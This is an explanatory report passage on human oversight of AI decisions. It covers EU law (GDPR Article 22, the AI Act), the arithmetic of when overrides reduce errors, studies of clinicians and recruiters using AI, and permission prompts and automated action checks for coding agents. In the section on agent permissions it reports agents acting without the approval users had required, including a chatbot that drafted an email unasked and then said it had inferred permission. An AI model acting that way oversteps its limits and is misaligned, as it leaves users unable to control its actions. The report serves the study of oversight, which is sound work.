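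Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that handles the correspondence of a research group's leader. It declines a meeting only when that is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, since they tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have wanted that, but someone who checked the refusals one at a time might find nothing wrong.

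A manager who does not review individual claims may notice a problem that case reviewers miss, but only by inspecting the results. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps documents and holds inspections that satisfy a checklist but change nothing. On Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the manager could be effective against errors that form a pattern, but would not know about an individual claim that the system wrongly refused. Baum and colleagues accept that some cases still need a human, so their instructions include rules for handing those cases back to a person. Their analysis of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it would need further work before it applied to an institution.

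### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the older of the two main EU provisions on human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

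The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this Article in the SCHUFA case (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023). It treated calculating the German woman's credit score as itself an automated decision, because such scores play "a determining role" in whether banks grant credit.

The Court was concerned about a gap in people's rights. SCHUFA had told the woman her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank generally could not give it because it did not have the information.

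The court also made clear that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. If the exception is a national law, that law must guarantee the person at least human intervention, a chance to express their view and a way to challenge the decision.

The Court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. The German court that referred the case found that banks refused "almost all" applicants with poor scores, but that finding is not a legal threshold. The benefits office also differs from SCHUFA because it runs the system itself and its own staff sign every decision. Still, a court applying the same reasoning would probably ask what happens when the system recommends a refusal. If the reviewers sign nearly every refusal without reading the file, Article 22 may apply despite their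 signatures.

Article 22 is a limited tool for improving oversight because it applies only when human involvement is missing or too slight to count. It gives little guidance on what a good overseer needs. It may even lead organisations to add a nominal reviewer in the hope of avoiding its prohibition.

The European Commission has proposed changing the Article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the Article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

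### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act says more about the overseer. Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Besides being able to override the system and stop it, overseers must be able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
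- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure in full. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Baum and colleagues point out that a deployer who substantially modifies a system can also take on the developer's duties. It is unclear whether writing detailed standing rules for an AI agent would count as such a modification.

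None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, includes access to essential services in this group, which would cover a benefits office. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act's general application date stayed the same, except for provisions with dates of their own, according to a timeline by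 the Future of Privacy Forum, FPF (2026).

### What the law leaves to the organisation

Sterz and colleagues compared the AI Act with their four conditions and found that it reflects most of them. The table extends the comparison to tracking and tracing, and also lists what an organisation would still have to decide for itself.

| Condition | What the AI Act requires | What the organisation still has to settle |
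|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can override and stop the system, and have the necessary authority | Whether managers let an override stand |
| Epistemic access | Overseers understand the system's limits and output, and have the necessary training | What overseers see of each case, and for how long |
| Self-control | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Workload, breaks and variety in the job |
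| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing directly | Targets, rewards and punishments |
| Tracking | Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and rights | Whose reasons count when they conflict |
| Tracing | Deployers assign oversight to competent people | Whether anyone both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it |

The case of the clerk without a file shows a gap in what the law requires an overseer to know. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14's list of abilities mentions the system's output but not its input. A clerk could understand the system's general limits and interpret its answer correctly without seeing the payslip that proves the answer wrong. A court might still find that such a clerk cannot detect anomalies, but the text does not expressly require anyone to show the clerk the file.

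The law most easily covers the expert without power, because Articles 14 and 26 require both the technical means to intervene and the authority to use them. They less clearly protect the reviewer whose manager punishes overrides. That reviewer has formal authority, but a lawyer could argue that it is not the "necessary" authority if using it means losing a promotion. The Act, however, regulates what people do and barely addresses their motives. Sterz and colleagues expect its large penalties to encourage compliance, which would give an organisation some reason to stop punishing overrides if it thought a regulator might find out.

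*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises how the Act divides oversight duties between developers and deployers, and finds that it lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight should last. The division of duties could also reproduce the problem of the programmers and the commanders, because a developer may know a system's weaknesses and a deployer may accept responsibility for its decisions without anyone doing both.

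The Act sets no minimum time per case. The best protection it gives the reviewer with 54 seconds is the general requirement that oversight be effective, along with the deployer's duty to provide support. European standards bodies are expected to fill in the details, but Sterz and colleagues note that meeting a technical standard only creates a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. The court would need evidence of whether people can catch a system's mistakes under such conditions. Ben Green, a critic of oversight laws, says lawmakers should have demanded that evidence first.

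## Whether overseers can tell wrong AI decisions from right ones

An overseer can always catch more of an AI system's mistakes by overriding it more often. In the benefits office, an overseer who reversed all 400 of the system's decisions in a day would correct the 20 wrong ones but make the other 380 wrong. The second premise of the argument for human control is that people can tell which decisions to refuse. Testing it takes two measurements: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that the overseer overrides, and the false override rate, which is the share of right decisions that the overseer overrides.

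### Detecting errors and being ready to override

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty. The theory separately measures how well someone can tell two situations apart and how much evidence they want before they act. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a count of right answers does not separate the two.

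Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who check AI decisions. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily people report an error when they see some evidence of one.

The reviewer in the benefits office finds some of the system's answers more suspicious than others, and overrides the system when the suspicion is strong enough. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and a right answer can look odd because the claimant has moved house three times in a year. A reviewer who starts acting on weaker suspicions will therefore catch more wrong decisions but also overturn more right ones. To catch more wrong decisions without overturning more right ones, the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill.

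According to Gaube and colleagues, badly designed interfaces, too little time to look, and gaps in attention, motivation or training can stop overseers from noticing the cues they need to detect errors.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but these are harder to define than factual mistakes such as a wrong date of birth, which everyone in the office can agree on. Reviewers with different standards of fairness will object to different decisions, so someone has to choose a standard before anyone can measure how well reviewers detect unfair refusals.

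### How overriding can add errors

Suppose the benefits office's reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10%. They correct 60 of the day's 100 wrong decisions and overturn 190 of the 1,900 right ones. The office now has 230 errors, 40 the reviewers missed and 190 they added, even though they are six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one.

Let p be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false override rate. If each override replaces a wrong decision with a right one or the reverse, errors fall only when pH is greater than (1−p)F, which means

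H/F > (1−p)/p

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrong decisions must therefore overturn less than about 3% of the right ones. The condition gets stricter as the system becomes more accurate. The ratio must exceed 3 if the system is wrong 25% of the time, and 99 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

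In other words, more than half of all overrides must be right. The reviewers above made 250 overrides, of which 60 (24%) were right. This version is often easier to check, because an office can re-examine the overridden decisions without knowing how many errors its staff missed.

People who override an AI's advice can make decisions less accurate. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, that ratio had to exceed 3 for their overrides to improve accuracy. Their final decisions were right 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

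The benefits office could tell its reviewers to override only when they are very sure. The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong decisions. Under that assumption, reviewers who cut the share of right decisions they override from 10% to 1% would also catch fewer wrong ones, about 21% instead of 60%. They would correct 21 wrong decisions but overturn 19 right ones, leaving 98 errors. The best possible level of caution would leave about 94. If reviewers were instead more suspicious and overrode 20% of right decisions, they would catch 76% of wrong ones but leave 404 errors.

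If these reviewers were better at detecting errors, so that the two bell curves were twice as far apart, the best level of caution would leave about 40 errors instead of 94. Under the AI Act, overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness that only makes them more suspicious could add errors.

So far, every error has counted the same, although refusing a valid claim may do far more harm than paying an invalid one. Let M be the harm from leaving a wrong decision in place and N the harm from overturning a right one. The condition becomes

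H/F > (1−p)/p × N/M

Suppose that a wrongful refusal is ten times as harmful as a wrongful payment, and that 5% of the system's refusals and 5% of its approvals are wrong. To reduce harm, the ratio of reviewers' hit rate to their false override rate must exceed 1.9 for refusals and 190 for approvals. Reviewers with a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10% have a ratio of 6, so they would reduce harm by checking refusals but increase it considerably by checking approvals. Out of 1,000 refusals, they would approve 30 valid claims and 95 invalid ones. Errors would rise but harm would fall, so the office would do best to show them only the refusals.

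### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

Lawmakers often hope that human overseers will catch discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as job and loan applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

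Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair system, advice from a generic system, or no advice. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders earned more if the person they chose had repaid more. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed advice from the generic systems as readily as advice from the fair ones. Those without AI had leaned towards women, but those who used the generic systems, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. With the fair systems, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not.

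Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They overrode some of the advice to suit their own preferences about whom to pick. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and the same group of people can evidently do both.

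The experiment was a hard test for the overseers because, by design, they saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI did and had nothing extra to check its advice against. The generic systems also predicted somewhat better who would do well, with about 91% accuracy compared with 85%, though the researchers did not check this on a separate set of applicants. A recruiter who ignored the generic system for the sake of fairness may therefore have given up money. Whether following it was an error depends on the standard used, as Langer and colleagues point out for unfairness in general.

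Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and small workshops. They thought people were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, and they doubted AI could rate an interview. But they saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

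### Physicians with a failing AI

People might do better at catching plain mistakes in their own field. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

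The physicians were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings. The AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so the physicians' overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

The AI's answers for the last ten sounds were all wrong, so physicians could be right only by overriding it. They were right 58% of the time (their hit rate), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly over the session. As the AI got worse, this group's final answers became less accurate than their first ones.

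Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest automation bias as one reason, because people can rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking carefully at the information, or start from the suggestion and look for evidence in its favour. Automation bias can make people less willing to override a machine, because they want stronger evidence before contradicting it. It can also make them worse at detecting the machine's errors, because they have stopped looking. Encouraging people to speak up would reduce their reluctance but wouldn't help them detect errors.

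Self-doubt may also have contributed. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion became less confident in those first answers, even though their accuracy did not decline. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. When they disagreed with the AI, they may have concluded that their own performance, rather than the AI's, was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

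A laboratory test of recorded sounds leaves out most of what a physician would normally know, such as the patient's other symptoms. The AI also always got worse in the same order, and the researchers cannot separate the effect of its total failure in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Physicians might find real malfunctions even harder to notice, because these may be subtler and a busy ward would add fatigue and time pressure.

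Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people alone. The physicians in the trial failed the first standard at the start and the second later. For the benefits office, comparison with the AI alone shows whether the reviewers are adding anything, and comparison with people alone shows whether the office should have bought the system.

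### Radiologists who were usually right

Radiologists provide some of the best evidence that people can oversee AI well. In a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. An AI tool flagged suspected clots so that radiologists could read those scans sooner, according to the trade publication RT Magazine. The tool and the radiologists disagreed on 2.2% of scans, about 715. Specialist chest radiologists found the original radiologist right in 88.7% of these disagreements and the AI right in 11.3%.

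By these figures, the radiologists corrected about 634 of the AI's errors and introduced about 81 of their own. They overrode only about one in 400 of the AI's right answers. They found 483 clots, 15% of all confirmed cases, that would otherwise have been missed.

Sensitivity, the share of clots that radiologists using the AI found, is harder to work out because a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed would not have caused a disagreement. The report gives a figure of 99.2%, which could be too high because of such misses. The specialists who settled the disagreements were also radiologists and may have tended to side with their colleagues. However, they would have had to be wrong very often to change the conclusion that the overrides reduced errors.

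Several other studies allow a similar check. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, which covers bleeding inside the skull, AI services made 338 errors on a set of scans, while radiologists who could see the AI's analysis made 16. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compares an AI's output with radiologists' reports, and *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, has results less favourable to the people. The table shows how often people were right when they and the AI disagreed, and includes the Northwell study.

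| What they were looking for | Who disagreed with the AI | How often the people were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | Radiologists | Over 99% |
| Bleeding inside the skull | Radiologists | At least 95% |
| Blood clots in the lungs | Northwell's radiologists | 89% |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | At least five radiologists at once | 88% |
| Breast cancer | Consultant radiologists | 45% |
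| Breast cancer | Junior residents | 33% |

Overriding reduces errors only if this share is above 50%. The figure for fractures is too high because it leaves out radiologists who disagreed with the AI alone or in small groups. The mammogram figures are below 50% even for consultants, so a hospital that always used its readers' answers instead of that AI's would have made more errors.

The results can also differ for the same disease. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI's findings with radiologists' reports for 3,316 patients who might have had a clot in the lungs. The radiologists missed 60 clots and wrongly reported nine, while the AI missed 23 and wrongly reported two. If those radiologists had been overseeing the AI and had overridden it whenever they disagreed, most of their overrides would have been mistakes.

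### When people stop disagreeing

In the largest of these studies, radiologists became much less likely to disagree with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for lung clots before and after their hospitals introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second year.

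Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that radiologists may have come to disagree with the AI less because they learned which flags to trust, or because of automation bias, meaning they stopped questioning the flags. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right. *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm* found a similar trend in 29,492 scans, with the odds of disagreement falling by about 8% each quarter.

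As with the benefits office's reviewers, a radiologist's rate of agreement with the tool did not show how carefully they were checking. The tool recorded how often each radiologist hovered over its alerts with the mouse. Radiologists who hovered over 8% of alerts and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81% of the clots it flagged, while radiologists in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the tool while the 45% group was examining its findings closely.

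Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Skill may explain some of this difference, but much of it could come from how much evidence each radiologist wanted before contradicting the tool. The effect of oversight on a patient could then depend on which radiologist was working that day.

### Child welfare workers and wrong scores

Evidence that overseers can spot errors also comes from outside medicine. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at a child welfare hotline who decided which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. An algorithm gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

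The malfunction was real and affected real cases, so the workers were not on their guard in the way that participants in an experiment might be. They also knew what the caller had said about the child, which the score did not take into account. Still, the fact that they were more likely to override wrong scores than right ones is not enough to show that the overrides reduced errors, as the benefits office example shows. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, cites the study as a promising example but describes the effectiveness of oversight as uncertain overall.

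### Why some overseers succeed

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Those experiments used AI that is now several years old, so the average matters less today than the conditions in which combinations do well. As the review *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises them, combinations are more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only part of it. In-Mind, which also draws on later research, reports that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate.

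This fits the evidence from radiology, where the AI services that looked for bleeding inside the skull were wrong on about 10% of scans and the radiologists were wrong much less often. But organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform their staff. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that the people who then oversee the system are the ones whose imperfections it was supposed to overcome.

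People can catch an AI's mistakes without being more accurate than it overall, if they make different mistakes. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made seven. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms, such as lymph nodes it mistook for clots, while the radiologists more often missed clots. Radiologists working with the AI can dismiss its false alarms and use it to find clots they overlooked.

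People also need some evidence besides the AI's answer to catch an error. A radiologist looks through hundreds of images from a single scan, whether or not the AI has flagged anything, and the child welfare workers had the caller's account. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the facts the AI had used. In the benefits office, a reviewer could get new evidence by phoning the claimant, but not by rereading the system's summary.

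A second AI may not provide independent evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems. The AI led teams to abandon a right answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one. Two systems trained on similar data may well make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look more credible.

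Human oversight can improve decisions more easily when people check the cases an AI is likely to get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which an AI had little confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. At that error rate, oversight can help even if people override a smaller share of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones, provided that they replace wrong answers with right ones. But showing people the AI's two likeliest answers made them less useful on these questions. Their accuracy improved only where the AI had been right, and where it had been wrong, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

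Overseers also need to find out whether their overrides were right, because otherwise they cannot learn which suspicions to act on. Radiologists sometimes get this feedback from later scans. Northwell also has a formal quality process for overseeing its AI tool across 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

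In the benefits office, feedback would come mainly from appeals. Claimants whom the office wrongly refused may appeal, but those it wrongly paid have little reason to complain. Reviewers who learned only from appeals could therefore become too willing to approve claims, unless the office also rechecked a random sample of decisions or planted known errors among the cases.

### When explanations help

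There is only weak evidence that people catch more errors when an AI explains its answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that confidence scores and explanations of which factors mattered do not reliably help people judge when to rely on AI, and can make over-reliance worse. In one disinformation study it reviews, written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

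*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* helps to show why explanations of AI advice can seem to work. Participants received the AI's overall advice either alone or with explanations, with separate advice for each type of data, or with both. They relied on the AI appropriately in 62% of cases with the overall advice alone and in 67% with both additions. But with both, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed the AI more often, which helped because it was right 75% of the time. Following it more often would have hurt their results if it had usually been wrong.

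People may also pay attention to the wrong parts of an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the best signs that an answer was right were that its explanation showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently, but people relied more on surface features such as quotations. An AI that writes fluent explanations with plenty of quotations could therefore win people's trust without being right more often.

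Even a clear and accurate explanation may not change what people do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a recruiter using the generic system could see that it raised a man's grade for being male. The professionals still followed it as readily as the fair system.

An explanation is probably most useful when it shows people where to look. The tool in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study displayed the image in which it had found a suspected clot and highlighted the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then open the full scan to check. Similarly, if the reason given for refusing a benefits claim was that the March payslip showed too high an income, a reviewer could open the payslip and see whether the system had misread a figure. If the reason was only that the claimant's income pattern was unusual,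 the reviewer would have little to check.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think about the case. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. The paper explains that people often over-rely on AI because checking takes effort, and a person who has worked through the case has already done most of that work.

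The heart-sound trial tested this method and found no overall benefit. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The groups, with only 24 people in each, were too small to conclude that the method does harm, but answering first did not protect these physicians from the AI's errors.

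Overseers may also reject correct AI decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, which would raise both the hit rate and the false override rate. If the system is right 95% of the time, the extra overrides could easily add more errors than they remove.

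Answering first seems most likely to help when people are good at the task without AI and confident enough to stand by their answers. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had the skill, at least compared with the AI in its later blocks, but their confidence was falling. To get around this, an organisation could record the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to another person, even if the reviewer then changed their mind. In the trial, this would have flagged many of the AI's errors that the physicians went on to accept.

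Recording first answers would also make oversight easier to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own view already matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. When the two differ, the final decision shows whether the person switched to the AI's answer, and a later check can show whether they should have. But this takes time. A benefits reviewer with 54 seconds would have to read the file, reach a decision, compare it with the system's and perhaps think again, so the office could realistically ask for a first answer on only a small share of its claims.

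## Approving the actions of AI agents

A reviewer in the benefits office judges finished decisions, each answering the same question about a different claim. Someone who gives an AI agent a task may instead have to judge a long series of actions that the agent chooses as it works, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages.

Suppose the office asks an agent to deal with 300 letters from claimants who have moved house. For each letter, the agent finds the claimant's record, changes the address, recalculates the housing payment, files the letter and sends a confirmation. If an employee had to approve each of these 1,500 actions and took ten seconds over each, the approvals would take more than four hours.

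The employee would also have a less definite standard for judging an agent's actions than for judging a claim. The benefit rules determine whether a claim is valid, whoever reviews it, but whether the agent should do something depends largely on what the employee asked for. An instruction like "deal with these letters" doesn't specify whether the agent may cut someone's housing payment. Each action can also look acceptable when the series does not, as with Baum and colleagues' AI secretary, where most of the meetings it declined were with students.

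A mistaken refusal, on the other hand, often causes only a short delay, because the agent can usually try another way of doing the task. In signal detection terms, people who oversee agents can therefore accept a higher false override rate than the benefits reviewers can.

### How a permission prompt works

Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from coding agents, which write and run software for developers. Much of it concerns Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to *Permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the product, Claude Code in Manual mode stops to ask permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command, which runs only if they approve it, so the user is what Baum and Laux call a gate.

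Users can reduce the number of prompts by telling Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. They can also write standing rules that allow certain commands, forbid them or always require a prompt. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a proposal, and it normally does not change the user's code until the user accepts the proposal. Another mode bypasses nearly all prompts.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced another option, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in the user's place. At the time, Claude Code asked the user by default about every file edit and shell command. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August and is now the default on every plan in the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

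A permission prompt shows the command an agent is about to run, which may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice (some reports involved both problems). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains.

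Some agents do not ask for approval when users would expect them to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated review that they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", still created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required.

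Michael and Roesner tested these products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. But the test results are a problem for the first premise of the argument for human control, which is supposed to be the easy one to check. An auditor who found the "Needs approval" setting on would reasonably conclude that the user approved every email draft.

### Why people approve nearly everything

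Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands that deserved approval, so the contrast with plans is more informative than the 97% alone. Users review an agent's plan before it starts work, when they are still thinking about what they want, while a permission prompt interrupts them in the middle of the work. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

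For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they handle AI agents' requests for permission. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

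Security researchers call this approval fatigue. But three quarters of these practitioners said they still looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to be practically equivalent, such as allowing any Python code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

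### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic wanted to measure how often people catch a dangerous command, so it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

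The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which makes it possible to work out the full results:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

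Having a person review the commands that the automated check let through would have caught six more in this trial, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The radiologists who worked with AI did well partly because they and the AI made different mistakes. Here, the testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people seem to have been no better at spotting the commands that the check missed.

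The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check blocked the same share throughout. Anthropic says users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily, so a developer can easily reach 50 prompts in a day.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers whose own files were at risk might check commands more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

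Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people, and the trial does not directly show anyone's attention fading. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The article also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked, so their false override rates are unknown. In a separate test described in Anthropic's earlier article, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work.

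These weaknesses could change the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to close it. If people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

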